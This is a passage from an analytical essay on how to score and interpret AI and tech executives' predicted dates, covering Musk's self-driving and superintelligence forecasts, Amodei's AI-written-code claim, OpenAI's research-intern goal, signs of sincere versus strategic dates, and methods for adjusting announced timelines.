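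*Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that on December 3 Musk told shareholders he was 99% confident that Tesla's driverless systems would work "everywhere on Earth next year". This was his personal forecast and isn't in Tesla's official guidance. He rarely attaches a probability to a date, so this forecast should be easier to score than most. People may still argue about whether "work" requires governments to allow the cars or only the software to be good enough.

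Musk has often said that his dates depend on regulators. In January 2026 he expected Europe and China to approve the supervised software by February. *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (刘, 2026) reported that in December he was still hoping for approval that month in China and across the European Union. Nine EU countries had approved it by then. But regulation can't account for most of the delays. Texas has few restrictions on driverless cars, yet Tesla did not carry passengers there without a safety monitor until January 2026.

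### Waymo and Cruise

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has a much larger service than Tesla, with more than 500,000 paid rides a week in October 2026. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Musk declared victory after Tesla's robotaxis drove more miles than Waymo's in Austin for one week that month, but that Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles nationally.

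Google and General Motors also missed their early dates for self-driving cars. In September 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, a delay ratio of about 1.6. General Motors announced in late 2017 that its Cruise division would launch robotaxis in big cities in 2019. Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022, a ratio of about 2.2, and GM stopped funding the business in December 2024.

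Both ratios are lower than most of Musk's, but each comes from a single famous statement. Still, they suggest that the whole industry underestimated the problem. Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles and had passed 200 million by August 2026. Progress was slow for a long time and then sped up, so a forecaster who had watched only the first few years would have had little idea when it would speed up.

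### Dates for human-level AI

Musk's dates for human-level AI are harder to score. In 2024 he said that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". The blogger jessicata, who collects and grades AI predictions every year on the forum LessWrong, judged this mostly false, though AI's uneven abilities made it difficult to grade. In 2025 Musk said that digital superintelligence, which he defined as "smarter than any human at anything", might arrive that year and, if not, would arrive "next year for sure".

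Musk will almost certainly miss this date as well if "anything" means everything. In 2026 AI solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations, but OpenAI's agents still often needed human help with less than a day's research work. A chess computer met the definition decades ago if "anything" means at least one thing. Musk postponed the date by a year between the two statements, as he often did with self-driving, but two statements are too few to establish a pattern.

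Other leaders' dates have not passed yet. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. Anthropic expected AI with the intellectual abilities of a Nobel Prize winner in late 2026 or early 2027. A reader of jessicata's list pointed out that this forecast is weaker than it sounds, because Anthropic described tasks lasting hours, days or weeks, while discoveries that win Nobel Prizes take years. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) would probably arrive during the US presidential term ending in January 2029.

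Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that AGI was probably three to five years away, or between 2028 and 2030. To meet his test for AGI, an AI would have to invent important hypotheses of its own, such as a new Riemann hypothesis, or work out relativity from what Einstein knew at the time. Proving existing conjectures would not count, so the mathematical results of 2026 don't show that he was too cautious. Hassabis also suggested in 2025 that AI might help cure all disease "within the next decade or so", but he said "maybe", so even complete failure by 2035 would not strictly prove him wrong.

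A forecast of "three to five years away" has no fixed deadline if the speaker repeats it every year. Hassabis's accuracy is therefore best judged against 2030, regardless of any later dates he gives. The forecast of his DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg is easier to track. In 2025 Legg remarked that it "now means a 50% chance of AGI in the next 3 years". The word "now" suggests that he had kept an older date as it came closer.

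### Ninety percent of the code

In March 2025 Amodei made a prediction precise enough to check. He described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months." He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI was writing "essentially all of the code". The word "may" makes this second statement a possibility, though people often quote it as a forecast. He also said programmers would still have to decide what to build and how to design it.

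In September 2025, when the six months ended, Amodei said that "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code came from its model Claude. Soon afterwards he told Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, that his prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some of the companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei replied, "on many teams, you know, not uniformly".

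The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disagreed in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a little over seven months after the prediction. He estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the lines Anthropic merged into its shared code, though a minority of teams had reached about 90%. The company-wide share might also have been close to 90% if it included throwaway scripts. His estimate relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders can't check all of it.

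The reported share of code written by AI rose quickly. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, wrote that AI had written all of his own code for over two months and "pretty much 100%" of the company's. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) reported that an Anthropic spokesperson put the company-wide figure at 70% to 90%. The spokesperson's range is probably more reliable, because Cherny was posting informally about a tool he runs.

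The share of code written by AI was far lower elsewhere. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, put the company's share at about 30% in April 2025. A study published in *Science* in January 2026 found that AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions that US programmers posted on the code-sharing site GitHub.

| What "the code" includes | Share written by AI | Verdict on "three to six months" |
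|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's most automated teams | About 90% in autumn 2025 | Roughly right |
| All Anthropic code, including throwaway scripts | Probably nearer 90% than 50% in autumn 2025 | Possibly right |
| Code merged at Anthropic | About 50% in autumn 2025, 70–90% in January 2026 | Too early by at least a few months |
| Code in general | About 29% of US Python functions on GitHub, in a January 2026 study | Much too early |

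Amodei was talking about jobs when he made the prediction and did not mention Anthropic, so most listeners would have thought of programmers in general. Greenblatt chose Anthropic because he thought this was the more generous reading. He expected AI to take 9 to 15 months to reach 90% of the code merged there. If we take the middle of Amodei's range, four and a half months, as his best guess, the delay ratio would be between 2 and 3.3. That is a much smaller error than Musk's for self-driving, though it looks worse if we count everyone's code.

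Greenblatt was more concerned that Amodei had called the prediction true than that he had made it. He recommended trusting Anthropic's precise published figures over Amodei's offhand remarks. Amodei has since made a prediction that covers more than writing code. In January 2026 he said that AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of a software engineer's work from start to finish. The later end of that range is January 2027.

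### OpenAI's research intern

On a livestream in October 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI's goals were to build an "intern-level" AI research assistant by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. He called the dates "plausible", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, but wrote in a summary of the livestream that "we may totally fail at this goal".

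OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the AI research intern should be able to handle work from start to finish and reliably propose follow-up experiments, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. He did not specify a threshold for success. By March 2026, OpenAI was describing the intern as a system for tasks that would take a person a few days (Heaven, 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*).

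On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition is close to the March description, but compared with the October 2025 one, it leaves out proposing follow-up experiments and adds "well-defined" and "under human direction".

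By the September definition, OpenAI met its date, with a delay ratio of about 1. Its data make it less clear whether it met the earlier description. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI also found that agents needed more steering as tasks became more complex, so tasks lasting several days probably needed even more help. High-level planning was only a tiny part of the agents' output.

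The interventions don't disprove the claim, because human interns need help too. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes a system in which people decide what to do and several agents work on limited parts of the task. That seems to fit an intern's job, but it is less like the assistant Pachocki described, which was supposed to suggest the next experiment.

OpenAI set the goal, defined it and measured the result. It could have prevented most of this argument by publishing a test in October 2025, such as a list of research tasks and the share the system had to finish without help. It can still do this for the automated researcher it wants by March 2028.

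On the same livestream, Altman was too cautious about when AI would make discoveries. He expected "small new discoveries" in 2026 and thought "big ones" were possible by 2028. In September 2026 AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics with a million-dollar prize for each. If this counts as a big discovery, it came at least fifteen months before 2028 began.

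### Leaders compared with other forecasters

Executives could have a poor record and still forecast better than everyone else. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Things they expected in six months generally took six to 18 months, a delay ratio of between 1 and 3. OpenAI's date for its research intern and Amodei's prediction about code, if it refers only to Anthropic, fall in or near that range.

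The other groups made the opposite mistake and underestimated progress. Superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions) and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was.

Todd includes his own errors. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most, but AI had reached 94% by September 2026. He blames this partly on uncertainty about whether a recent acceleration would last, which led him to assume a rate of progress halfway between the old trend and the new one. Progress followed the new trend. He also gave AI only a 7% chance of solving an important open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027.

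The research group Epoch AI scored 421 people's forecasts of AI's progress through 2025. Most of the forecasters were early in their careers and already expected AI to advance quickly. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The table combines their median forecasts with some that Todd scored.

| What they forecast | Forecasters | Forecast | Result |
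|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | Epoch AI's 421 | 40% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September |
| Fixing real software problems (SWE-bench Verified), end of 2025 | Epoch AI's 421 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld), end of 2025 | Epoch AI's 421 | 60% | 72.6% |
| Hacking competition tasks (Cybench), end of 2025 | Epoch AI's 421 | 62% | 82% |
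| AI solves a major open math problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | Epoch AI's 421 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem, end of 2025 | Epoch AI's 421 | 2% | About 0.6% |

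The AI researchers expected a result to take about 29 years, but it took 21 months. None of Musk's errors in the other direction was nearly as large. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was much closer when he said in 2025 that world-class AI mathematicians were likely within a year. Gary Marcus, a critic of AI companies, called one of Schmidt's forecasts about mathematics "pure fantasy".

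Company leaders may have had an advantage because they saw unreleased models months before anyone else. They may also have been lucky, since someone who is always optimistic will look accurate when progress is fast, and progress was unusually fast in the 18 months Todd considered. If it had returned to its older trend in 2025, the leaders' forecasts might have been years too early, and the superforecasters might have done best.

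### Capability, deployment and economic effects

An executive's date for AI can refer to when it becomes capable of something, when people can use it in ordinary life, or when it affects the economy. For example, cars might be able to drive themselves across Texas in 2027, carry paying passengers there in 2029, and noticeably reduce the number of taxi drivers in 2035.

Recent dates for AI capabilities have been the most accurate, though some capabilities arrived much earlier than forecast. Companies can train a new model in months and immediately test it on thousands of problems. Mathematics suits this well because an AI doesn't need approval to write a proof, and a wrong proof doesn't injure anyone.

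Dates for deployment have been much less reliable. A robotaxi has to handle rare situations on real streets, and one bad crash can shut down the whole service. Before Tesla's cars can work everywhere, each country has to write rules for them, and insurers and courts have to decide who pays after a crash. Companies adopt software faster, but unevenly. AI was writing most of the code at Anthropic but less than a third elsewhere, although customers could buy the same models. An executive who judges the world by her own company's engineers will expect change too soon.

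AI companies' revenue grew faster than even optimistic forecasters expected. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together had about $6.4 billion in annualized revenue at the end of 2024. A year later, the total with xAI included was nearly five times that. Todd's median forecast for the end of 2026, $225 billion across the leading companies, may be too high. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on national output or employment by now. None of these forecasts came from executives, whose revenue forecasts might be more or less accurate because they can see their own sales.

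### Why the scores are uncertain

Only a few of the cases are independent. Nearly all of Musk's twenty or so misses came from one mistake, underestimating how hard it is to build a car that can drive itself. They are much less useful for judging his dates for rockets, or another executive's dates for chatbots. Forecasts from different AI companies are connected too, because all of them depend on how fast the same methods improve.

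The results also depend on when we score the forecasts. Until the event happens, we can score only the dates that have already passed, so the group always looks too optimistic. Suppose ten executives each name a different year between 2025 and 2034 for the same event. If it has not happened by the end of 2027, we can score only the three who named 2025, 2026 and 2027, and all three were too early. If it then happens in 2028, the six who named later years turn out to have been too late.

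This may help explain why two scorecards disagree. jessicata found that the predictions about 2025 she had collected mostly overestimated AI, while Todd, writing in October 2026, found that almost everyone had underestimated it. By then AI had solved problems that many forecasters had expected to take decades, so he could count those forecasts as too late. He also relied heavily on surveys that put the same questions to many people, while she picked out notable individual statements. She warns that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI.

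Grading dates only as right or wrong hides the size of the errors. In 2024, the forecaster Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. jessicata correctly marked this false. But AI solved one of the problems within the first nine months of 2026, so McLau was much closer than the researchers who had expected this to take until 2054.

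Critics also remember misses better than hits. Musk's prediction of a million robotaxis appears in almost every article about his dates. Few people remember his June 2025 prediction that a Tesla would drive itself from the factory to a customer's home by June 28, which one did, though the trip was only about 15 miles. Executives who avoid numbers give critics fewer misses to cite. Greenblatt worried that his criticism of Amodei might encourage executives to do this, and said he would make a point of praising those who make checkable short-term predictions.

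## How can an outsider tell which kind of date has been given?

A track record takes years to collect, and most people who hear a date have to act on it sooner. An engineer with a job offer can't wait to see whether the product ships, but she can look at how the speaker worded the date, whether other audiences heard the same one, and what the company is spending. The table shows how these signs tend to look when an executive believes the date, wants to hurry staff, or wants to influence outsiders.

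| Sign | Sincere forecast | Motivational deadline | Strategic date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "I expect", ideally with a probability | "Goal", "target", "we have to" | Confident about the date, vague about the product |
| Range and definition | A range, and a test of success written beforehand | A single day and a detailed list of work | A description that several outcomes would fit |
| Who grades it | Anyone with public data | Managers, in private | The company, afterwards, or nobody |
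| Other audiences | They hear the same date | Staff hear an earlier date than customers | Each hears the date most likely to persuade it |
| Timing | After new results or a schedule review | At the start of a project | Before a share sale, a launch or a vote |
| Repetition | Moves when there is news, with reasons | A new early date follows each miss | Always stays close enough to be exciting |
| Spending | Fits the stated probability | Budgets allow for a later finish | Little that depends on meeting the date |

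Real dates seldom fit one column all the way down, and every sign has innocent explanations.

### The words and the test of success

The wording of a date can change as people repeat it. In an October 2025 post, reproduced in *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025), Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had "set internal goals" of an AI research intern by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. The Information called the same dates a "very specific prediction" by the company's chief scientist. Bellan (2025) wrote in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028* that OpenAI was "tracking toward" them.

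Constantin (2026), in *‘We now have an AI research intern’*, reports that in September 2026, after OpenAI had declared the first goal met, Altman told developers that the company had predicted this a year earlier. "Predicted" may be Constantin's word and not Altman's. But if OpenAI had failed, it could have pointed out that it had only announced a goal. An outsider should therefore write down the exact words on the day a date is announced.

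Even the exact words can mislead. Some people say "goal" about something they fully expect because they dislike boasting, and lawyers edit what executives sign. A stated probability helps, but it may have no basis. In tips that O'Reilly published, McConnell warns against calling an estimate "90% confident" without numbers to back it up. Musk's 99% probability that driverless Teslas will work everywhere in 2027 is easy to score, but a listener should still ask what he based it on.

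A definition of success shows more about a speaker's intentions if she publishes it in advance. Asked in October 2025 when AGI would arrive, Altman said OpenAI's goal was an automated researcher and that the company would "define what that means rather than satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) later complained that OpenAI had also taken the measurements and published the grade.

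Self-grading is a weak sign of bad faith, because only OpenAI can see how its researchers use its AI agents, so even an honest forecaster would have to grade itself. An outsider learns more by checking which parts of the original statement appear in the later announcement. Altman's post described an intern "running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs", the chips that run AI models, but OpenAI's announcement in September 2026 gave no number of chips.

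Tejal Patwardhan, a research lead at OpenAI, said later that month that the company's models finished more than a third of day-long research tasks without human help. OpenAI would have kept an advance promise to reach a quarter of the tasks, but probably not a promise to reach half.

### One date for suppliers and another for shareholders

Musk once explained a motivational deadline while he was setting it. In May 2016 he told stock analysts that the parts for Tesla's Model 3 had to be ready by July 1, 2017. He then asked whether volume production would start that day and answered, "Of course, not," because a car needs every one of its several thousand parts and Tesla could not build it with only 99% of them ready. But he still wanted everyone to take the date seriously, with penalties for anyone who missed it, as Korosec (2016) reports in *Elon Musk Already Has a Model 3 Supplier Problem*.

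Musk called the July 1, 2017 deadline for Model 3 parts an "impossible date", according to Electrek's *Tesla sets July 1st 2017 as deadline for Model 3 parts*. Tesla's shareholder letter that week (2016) gave late 2017 for the start of volume production and deliveries. The two audiences were given different dates, but neither was deceived, because the dates were for different events and Musk explained the difference in public.

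On the same call, Musk estimated that Tesla could build 100,000 to 200,000 Model 3s in the second half of 2017. This looked much more like a sincere forecast, since he gave a range. Tesla built fewer than 3,000. The company had raised $1.46 billion by selling shares in the month of the call, so Musk had a reason to sound hopeful. But people can make errors this large honestly, and nothing in the public record shows what he privately expected.

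A case from 2021 comes closer to showing a private disagreement. Claims Journal (2021) reports that in January Musk told investors he was "highly confident" that a Tesla would drive itself more reliably than a person that year. On March 9, officials at California's Department of Motor Vehicles asked Tesla about such claims. Miguel Acosta, one of the officials, wrote in a memo that "Elon’s tweet does not match engineering reality per CJ". CJ Moore was a director of Tesla's driver-assistance software.

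The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla engineer told California DMV that Elon Musk overstated self-driving capability* (2021) quotes more of the memo, in which Tesla's representatives told the officials that Musk was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement" and that they couldn't say whether that rate would be enough by the end of the year. Both statements weaken the forecast, but the extrapolation also offers a sincere explanation for it. Someone who saw the software improve quickly for a few months and assumed it would continue to do so could honestly have been highly confident.

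The memo would be much stronger evidence about Musk's sincerity if it showed that Moore had told him the same thing before January. It is also an official's summary of a conversation. Companies can shade what they tell regulators as well as investors, and Tesla had a reason to sound modest to this regulator because California requires permits for more autonomous cars.

### The constant-distance test

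If an executive says every year that a product will arrive next year, she doesn't seem to be learning from her missed dates. We can measure how fast her date slips by dividing the change in the date by the time between two of her statements. The result is 0 if she keeps the original date, 1 if the date stays the same distance away, and more than 1 if it gets further away.

Musk's dates for AI smarter than any human score about 1. In 2024 and again in 2025, he expected it by the end of the following year. In January 2026, he said in Davos that it might come "by the end of this year", and "no later than next year", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026), he testified in court on April 28 that it could come as soon as 2027, which had been his latest year in January.

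An honest forecaster can also fail the test. Suppose a product depends on one breakthrough that has a 50% chance of happening each year, regardless of what happened before. Every year until the breakthrough happens, she should give a 50% chance of success within the next year.

In practice she will not know the yearly chance. Suppose she starts out 80% sure that it is 50%, and thinks that otherwise it is 10%. She should then give the product a 42% chance of arriving in the first year. Seven misses in a row are far more likely if the yearly chance is 10%, so after them she should give the eighth year only about a 12% chance. She could still sincerely say that the product might arrive next year, but she would need strong new evidence to be as confident as she was at the start.

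New evidence about AI did appear nearly every year, which is one reason to be cautious about applying the test to Musk's AI dates. The test works better on his dates for self-driving cars because he gave more of them. It can't reveal his motive in either case, since stubborn optimists and people who use dates to raise money both fail it.

OpenAI's date for an automated researcher has scored 0 so far because it has not moved. It was 29 months away in October 2025, and OpenAI repeated it in September 2026, with 18 months left. Tesla also kept its July date for the Model 3. In spring 2017 it told shareholders that the car was "on track for initial production in July" (Tesla, 2017). But initial production can mean a handful of cars, and volume production was a separate promise. A company can keep its date by delivering less, so an outsider should also track the promised result.

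Dates can also move for good reasons. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved two to three years later in nine months. That gives a score of roughly 3 or 4, which looks much worse than Musk's. But he moved the date about two years before the old one would have passed, and his group published both medians. Musk has tended to name a new year for self-driving when the old one was running out. A revision before the deadline suggests that the forecaster is following the evidence rather than just replacing a date that has run out.

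### What spending proves

Economists call an action a costly signal if it would be too expensive for someone who was bluffing. AI companies' contracts for computing power look like strong examples. A commenter in cachecow's thread *SpaceX S-1* quoted a passage from SpaceX's prospectus describing a contract under which Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month for computing power through May 2029, or about $45 billion over three years.

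Anthropic clearly expects to need a lot of computing power. But it can use the chips to serve its existing customers even if AI never matches a Nobel Prize winner, so the contract is weak evidence about its dates for such AI. Costly signals give the best evidence when the company profits from them only if the date holds.

Even those can come from someone who expects to be late. Suppose the chief executive from the earlier sections can spend $100 million on a production line that will earn $1 billion if the product is ready by December and nothing otherwise. She should build it if she thinks the product has more than a 10% chance of being ready by then. In general, the spending shows only that she thinks the probability of being on time is higher than the cost divided by the payoff. If a technology could be worth trillions, a company might sensibly spend billions on a 1% chance that it arrives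 on time, while still expecting it to be late.

Announced spending is weaker evidence than a signed contract. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported Altman's two goals together with OpenAI's plans for $1.4 trillion of computing power. A company with such plans may well believe in rapid progress, but it also needs other people's money to carry them out, and early dates help it raise that money.

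Hiring is easier to observe. Musk said in Davos that Tesla would probably sell humanoid robots to the public by the end of 2027. If Tesla expects to meet that date, it should be recruiting people to sell and repair the robots well before then. But hiring a few dozen people costs Tesla very little, and they can move to another project if the robots are late.

A public bet is harder to explain away. Someone who is 99% confident should be willing to risk $99 to win $1. But a billionaire would feel the loss only if the stake were enormous, and a lost bet can be cheap publicity.

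Share sales are ambiguous too. An executive who sells her own shares just before a promised breakthrough may doubt it, or she may have a tax bill to pay. A company that sells new shares may need the money to meet its date.

Contingency plans can show how uncertain a leader is. If she announces a December launch but arranges enough cash to last until the following autumn, she has at least considered being late. An honest forecaster with a wide range of possible dates would naturally do this, but so would someone who had set December only to hurry her staff. Having no such plan would be more worrying, because she would then be either overconfident or counting on new investors to rescue her.

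### Emails and testimony from Musk v. OpenAI

Lawsuits sometimes make private documents public, and these can settle questions that public evidence can't. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued it and its leaders for turning a nonprofit into a moneymaking business. A jury sided with OpenAI after a three-week trial in spring 2026, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*.

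The dispute made years of emails public, and the ones discussed here show leaders choosing announcements for their effect. In 2015, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, planned to raise $100 million to start the company. Musk wrote that they should announce $1 billion "to avoid sounding hopeless", according to OpenAI. He offered to cover whatever other donors didn't provide, so the figure was a commitment as well as publicity. None of these emails contains a private date that differs from the public date for the same event, which would be the best evidence of a strategic date.

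In February 2016 Musk wrote that OpenAI needed a significant result within six to nine months so that talented people would "sit up and take notice". This was a target, and Ilya Sutskever, the research director, then considered what would fit it. He replied the same day that OpenAI could achieve a conventionally significant result in that time, but that a field-altering one would take longer.

Altman also had rivals in mind when he emailed OpenAI's board in October 2022 to say that he wanted to release a small language model soon, before Stability AI or someone else did. He thought this "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". Willison (2026) quotes the email, which became public in the lawsuit. It is unusually direct evidence of a strategic motive, though it concerns when to release a model, not a date he gave the public.

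Private forecasts aren't always sincere either. In a July 2017 email to Musk, which OpenAI (2024) later published, Sutskever wrote that within three years robotics should be completely solved and AI should prove a long-standing theorem. He also expected OpenAI to "completely solve" the problem of adversarial examples, tiny changes to an image that fool an AI, in less than two months, but researchers were still struggling with it years later.

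In the same email, Sutskever asked for money to grow from 600 GPUs to 5,000 and from 55 staff to 200 by January 2020. Musk was a major donor. An outsider can't tell whether Sutskever made the forecasts bolder to win the funding or wanted the funding because he believed the forecasts. His shorter-term forecasts were more accurate. In June he had predicted that OpenAI would solve the one-against-one version of the video game Dota 2 within a month. Its AI beat the world's best players two months later, in August.

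OpenAI chose which of these emails to publish on its website, and the ones it chose supported its side. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, testified that Musk seemed determined to pursue AGI aggressively at a staff meeting in February 2018, because he feared that another company would get there first and might misuse it. Achiam objected to the rushed timeline, The American Bazaar (2026) reports. As an OpenAI employee, Achiam also has an interest in the dispute, but he had little reason to falsely credit Musk with a sincere fear, so that part of his account is fairly credible.

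Former employees may speak more freely, though many still have a stake. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, said in video testimony that Altman did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. But she was talking about his honesty in general, not his dates, and she has since founded a rival company. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and no longer needs to impress its investors, yet he kept forecasting AGI within a few years. This is some evidence that people inside AI companies sincerely believe in early dates, though they may join these companies because they already hold that belief.

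### Altman's goals and Musk's forecast

Altman's October 2025 post is fairly easy to classify as an announcement of targets, because he called the dates goals, gave no probability and said that OpenAI might completely fail. OpenAI's researchers use the first product heavily. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay. OpenAI has kept its date for the full AI researcher, but that date isn't a commitment, because the company says it will slow down or stop if it can't make its systems safe enough.

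We can be more than 90% confident that Altman's dates were targets, but it is much harder to say why he announced them. He wrote that being open about them was in the public interest. Bellan points out that he announced them on the day OpenAI completed its restructuring into a public benefit corporation, a company with both shareholders and a public mission. He also presented them alongside a huge spending plan. He may have wanted both to inform the public and to attract investors. We also don't know whether he set the dates earlier than he expected to meet them, which would make them motivational deadlines.

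Musk said in Davos that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of 2026 and would be by 2027 at the latest. His statement has the form of a forecast, not a target or a commitment, because he was talking about AI in general and not only his own company's. He gave a range of dates but didn't define "smarter" or say how to check the prediction.

The timing of Musk's prediction suggests a strategic purpose. Air Mail mentioned it alongside SpaceX's coming share sale, and SpaceX bought his AI company, xAI, soon afterwards. In mid-2025 xAI was spending a billion dollars a month more than it took in. Predicting that powerful AI will arrive soon could help persuade investors to cover that shortfall.

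But Musk seems to have held similar beliefs when he had less to sell. In the private email of February 2016, seven years before he started xAI, he guessed that the chance of Google's DeepMind building "a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two to three years, though perhaps not 50%. He was also urging OpenAI to hire faster, so even this guess may have been meant to motivate, and he added that it is "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". In Davos he ended by recommending that people be optimistic and wrong "rather than a pessimist and right", and someone who thinks this way could give early dates all his life and believe each of them.

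His court testimony is weaker evidence of sincerity than it might seem. He was under oath, but it is almost impossible to convict anyone of perjury for an opinion about the future, and he benefited from persuading the jury that a great deal was at stake. The Davos statement was probably a sincere forecast from someone who leans toward early dates and also benefits from them. About 70% confidence seems right, much lower than for Altman's goals, because Altman said what kind of statement he was making and Musk left listeners to guess.

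### Is it worth guessing at motives?

A skeptic could reply that inferring a speaker's motives is unreliable, and that her record is a better guide to her next date. The trial supports the first point. After two weeks of testimony, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that no "smoking-gun document" had emerged, and the judge said the case would depend on whom the jurors believed. The jurors had sworn witnesses and thousands of private messages to go on, while most people judging a date have only a headline.

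Combining several signs helps less than it appears to, because the signs may share a cause. Suppose a sign is twice as common with strategic dates as with sincere ones. An outsider who thinks a date is 50% likely to be strategic should raise that to 67% after seeing the sign, and to 89% after seeing three independent signs of the same strength. But a coming share sale could explain a confident tone, a vague definition and the timing, in which case all three together are only slightly stronger evidence than one.

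The skeptic is also right that motives often make no difference to the prediction. A customer who paid for self-driving software in 2019 would have done well to look at Musk's earlier missed dates and ignore whether he was sincere. An outsider who can consult a long record of similar dates can skip most of the signs in the table.

But she has to classify the dates before she can build that record. If she scored July 1, 2017 as a forecast of Model 3 production, she would count a miss against Musk for a date he had publicly called impossible. If she left out his estimate of 100,000 to 200,000 cars because it came from the same call, she would omit one of his worst misses. She can classify the dates without knowing his private motives, because his words usually show what kind of statement he made.

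Many speakers also lack a long record of past dates to check. Only one of Altman's two dates for automated research has passed, and OpenAI itself judged whether it was met. Until the other arrives in March 2028, outsiders can judge it only by the signs.

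## How far should an outsider adjust an executive's date?

A university deciding how many research assistants to hire in 2028 can't wait to see whether OpenAI builds its automated researcher by March of that year. It needs a date of its own. It can get one by correcting OpenAI's date for how such dates have turned out before, as reference class forecasting does with a planner's estimate:

1. Fix the definition. Copy out what the speaker said would exist by the date, and decide what evidence would show that it does.
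2. Classify the date from the speaker's words and the other signs, and compare it with past dates of the same type where enough of them exist.
3. Work out the delay ratio of each past date the speaker gave, including dates for things that still haven't arrived.
4. Combine the speaker's ratios with those of similar speakers, and multiply the announced time by the result.
5. Compare the answer with trends and with forecasts from outside the company. If they are far apart, find out why before averaging them.

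An outsider has to choose the definition first, because if she leaves it until the end, she will be tempted to pick whichever one makes her forecast look right.

### Promises that are still unmet

Leaving out unmet promises because they have no final delay ratio removes the worst results. Of nine dates Elon Musk gave for Tesla's self-driving cars, Tesla met three roughly on time, on a generous reading: supervised software for all North American buyers, driverless rides in Texas and the start of Cybercab production. Someone who used only those three would conclude that Musk's dates need no correction. The other six have ratios of at least 2 so far, and the median of all nine is over 3. An outsider can work this out without knowing when the late promises will be met, because their ratios are already above the median.

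With fewer dates, or more recent ones, the calculation needs more care. Medical researchers have the same problem when patients are still alive at the end of a trial, and they use the Kaplan–Meier method, which keeps each patient in the calculation for as long as the researchers followed them. Suppose an executive has four past dates. Two of the products arrived, with ratios of 1 and 1.5. The other two have not arrived, and their ratios have reached 1.2 and 2 so far.

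At a ratio of 1, one of the four products had arrived, leaving 75% outstanding. The product at 1.2 then drops out of the calculation because its later outcome is unknown. At 1.5, one of the two remaining products arrived, which halves the outstanding share to 37.5%. She therefore has more than a one-in-three chance of taking over 1.5 times as long as she announced, whereas counting only her finished products would put that chance at zero.

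A canceled product is different, because it will never arrive. It belongs with the latest results, not among the ones that dropped out.

### Why a short record needs help

One on-time delivery may be skill or luck, so the fewer past dates a speaker has, the more an outsider should rely on the record of similar speakers. A simple rule gives the speaker's own record a weight of n / (n + k) and similar speakers' record the rest. Here n is the number of her past dates, and k is the variance of a single speaker's ratios divided by the variance of average ratios across speakers. If the two variances are equal, k is 1, so a speaker's own record gets half the weight after one date and 80% after four.

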